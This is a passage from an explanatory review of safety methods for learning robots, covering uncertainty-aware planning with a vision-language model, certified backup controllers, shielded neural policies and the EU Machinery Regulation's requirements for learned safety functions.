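There may then be no plan, because removing a ring that might not be there isn't always possible either. Azran and colleagues let the user adjust $\theta$ in such cases. Lowering it would be a bad idea in surgery, where the robot should look again instead. They intend to add deliberate looking in future work.

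Their main guarantee is about whether the true state is on the list. Let $e_f$ be the gap between the probability that the system gives to fact $f$ and the truth, which is 1 or 0. The true state is on the list if

$$\sum_f e_f < \theta.$$

The system gives the true state a probability of at least $\prod_f (1-e_f)$, which is at least $1 - \sum_f e_f$ and therefore more than $1-\theta$. The other states together have a probability below $\theta$, so the list's total probability can't reach $\theta$ unless it includes the true state. A plan that works from every listed state therefore works from the true state, as long as the action model is correct.

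This condition is strict. A board with four rings and eight pegs has 32 possible facts about which ring is on which peg. With $\theta = 0.9$, the average error for these facts must be below 2.8 percentage points, even if the system makes no other errors.

Azran and colleagues also prove that repeated looks eventually make the errors small enough, under three assumptions. The scene has to stay the same, every fact has to be visible in some minimum share of the images, and whenever a fact is visible, the model has to rate the correct answer as more likely by at least a fixed margin. If the model assigns the correct answer a probability of 60% on each look, nine looks raise the system's confidence in it from 50% to 97%.

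If the errors are persistent, the same arithmetic makes the robot more confident in a wrong answer. If glare on an occupied peg makes the model assign "free" a probability of 60% on every look, the system will be 97% sure after nine looks that the peg is free. The last assumption excludes this case, but a fixed camera above shiny instruments could easily produce it.

In a simulated household, with GPT-4.1 as the vision-language model, RoVLaP completed 87% of the simple tasks, 57% of the medium ones and 67% of the hard ones. A version that treated every answer as certain completed 40%, 21% and 0%. These results are encouraging, but judging by the percentages, there were probably only about nine hard tasks. Both methods produced a valid first plan on 22% of those tasks, so RoVLaP's advantage there came from what happened after the first plan. The results also measure completed tasks rather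 than accidents.

### A safe destination and a dangerous path

The ring rules determine where an arm may go but not how it gets there. Meli and Fiorini assume that each action name corresponds to a ready-made movement. Even if the red peg is free, a green ring on a neighbouring peg may be in the way, and an arm that travels too low will knock it off. The rules permit only one action at a time, but the moving arm can still hit the one that is waiting.

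If a robot checks a rule's conditions only before it moves, it won't detect a hand that arrives partway through the movement. It needs a monitor that keeps checking as it moves, and a safe action to take when the monitor finds a problem.

Kumar, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Demonstrations Meets Symbolic Control*, provide both for motions that a robot has learned from demonstrations. Before the task starts, their program prepares a backup controller:

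1. It divides all the positions and velocities of the arm's tip into a grid of cells.
2. For each cell and each permitted acceleration, it works out every cell that the tip could reach in the next interval, allowing for disturbances up to a stated size.
3. It removes the cells that are too close to an obstacle. Among the rest, it finds those from which the backup controller can always reach the goal without entering a removed cell.

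During the movement, the monitor predicts where the next learned command would take the tip. If every possible result lies in the certified cells, the robot carries out the command. If not, the backup controller substitutes a certified acceleration that stays as close as possible to the learned motion. The monitor checks ten times a second in simulation and five times a second on a physical arm.

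In 300 simulated trials, 217 of them with fixed obstacles, the arm never collided and it reached the goal 96% of the time. With an existing safety filter, which uses mathematical functions to mark the boundary of the safe region, the arm collided in 18% of the trials and reached the goal in 66%. The comparison may slightly favor the new method, because the researchers ran the filter with the settings from its original paper. The new method's 13 failures came mainly from running out of time and from joints exceeding their limits. The calculation doesn't account for the joints, because the grid describes only the tip of the arm.

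The proof that the backup controller avoids obstacles depends on several conditions. The grid has to include everything that could happen next, and its safe and goal cells have to match the real ones. The arm has to accelerate roughly as commanded, which it might not do if a ring snags on a peg. The obstacle map has to match the real board to within the safety margin. This margin also has to cover the gripper, because the calculation treats the tip as a point. In the ring task, it would have to cover the held ring too.

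The backup controller can protect against some grounding errors, but not those where the camera misses a ring, because that ring won't be on the map. A blue ring 10.3 mm from the tip of the red peg may not count as being "on" the peg, but it is still an obstacle. Kumar and colleagues require the target to lie outside the safety margin of every obstacle, so there would be no certified motion to that peg. The controller could even make up for a rule that lacks the condition "free", provided the camera sees the ring. The team would have to update the map for each action, though, because an arm that is about to grasp a ring has to be allowed to touch it.

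For moving obstacles, the program recalculates the certified cells while the arm is moving. The guarantee then also depends on the program always finding a solution and updating at least as fast as the surroundings change. If it finds no solution, the robot may carry out the unchecked command. A surgical robot should default to a safe stop instead. In the test on a physical arm, the system requested an update every 400 milliseconds and had a prediction of how a virtual obstacle would move. A hand moving at one metre per second travels 40 cm between updates, and its path is harder to predict.

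### How much of a safety module can a proof cover?

Distance sensors can also protect a hand that the rules can't mention, because they detect it as an obstacle. *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* uses such sensors in its indoor tests, where a neural network chooses each action from laser distance readings and a summary of the scene. The network, with two layers of 32 units, is small enough for a verification program to search for regions of inputs for which it never chooses a forbidden action. These regions made up 99% of the possible inputs in a simple two-dimensional task, and 79% to 91% in three navigation settings. For all other inputs, a program called a shield checks each action and replaces it if it is unsafe.

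The certificate is partly statistical. The verification program aimed for at most 0.5% of the certified region to be unsafe, with 99.99% confidence. This is a share of the possible inputs, and a robot doesn't visit all inputs equally often. The paper bounds the rate of safety violations by

$$\rho \times \bar d \times \mu,$$

where $\rho$ is the unsafe share of the certified region, $\mu$ is the size of that region as a share of all inputs, and $\bar d$ measures how strongly the robot concentrates on its most common inputs. A value of 1 means that it visits all of them equally. If $\bar d$ is 100, the bound for the setting with 79% certified is $0.005 \times 100 \times 0.79$, or about 40%, which is useless as a guarantee.

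The measured rates were much better than that. In simulation, the robots had no violations with the shield. Without it, the violation rate in the navigation settings was between 1.3% and 2.7%. In one of these settings, however, the shield lowered the success rate from 80% to 68%. A physical robot had no collisions in 18 runs with the shield, and a collision rate of 28% without it. It reached its goal in 61% of runs either way. By the usual calculation for a series of passed tests, 18 runs without a collision are still consistent with a true collision rate of up to 15%.

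The protection covers only hazards that the safety sensors can detect. The paper gives the example of a glass that a robot shouldn't put near the edge of a table, a hazard that a distance reading can't reveal. The monitor can keep an arm away from a hand without a predicate for hands, but hazards that depend on what an object is still require a predicate for that object.

### What European law asks of learned safety functions

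The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), the new Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027. It requires manufacturers to begin with the hazards, including those from foreseeable misuse, and then to remove or reduce the risks. A hand over the board should come up in such an assessment whether or not the robot has a predicate for it. Several of the detailed requirements bear directly on learned rules:

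- Errors in the control logic must not lead to hazardous situations.
- Neither the machine nor its operators may change its settings or rules in a way that could lead to a hazardous situation, even while it is learning.
- A machine with "self-evolving" behaviour must stay within its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at all times.
- If part of a protective device fails or is missing, the moving parts must stop or must not start.

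The requirement about changing rules would be a problem for live teaching as Meli and Fiorini tested it, because some of their rules became more permissive after corrections. If a backup controller counts as a protective device, the requirement about failed protective devices would forbid carrying out an unchecked command when the controller returns no answer.

A European Parliament summary lists six categories that need an assessment by a third party, including components that use machine learning, have self-evolving behaviour and perform a safety function. It isn't obvious which systems count as self-evolving. Intertek, a testing company, argues in *Self-Evolving Behaviour in Machinery* that the term may include models that no longer change after training. Manufacturers therefore have a reason to use learned rules only for planning and to leave preventing injuries to a separate controller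 that doesn't learn, although an assessor might not accept that division in every case.

The regulation exempts machines built specially for research and used temporarily in laboratories, which probably includes a peg transfer robot at a university. A robot that operates on patients must also comply with medical device law.

The requirements for AI in machinery are still changing. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems will no longer apply directly to machinery. The European Commission has to add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. Until machinery has its own standards for high-risk AI, a manufacturer can rely on the standards written for the AI Act.

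Technical standards set more specific requirements. ISO 10218, the main standard for industrial robots, was revised in 2025 and doesn't cover medical robots. ISO 13849, which applies to the safety-related parts of machine controls, grades safety functions by how often they may fail dangerously. At level d, the second highest, the limit is one dangerous failure per million hours of operation. This limit makes sense for a relay that wears out at random, but not for a faulty rule, because its failures aren't random.
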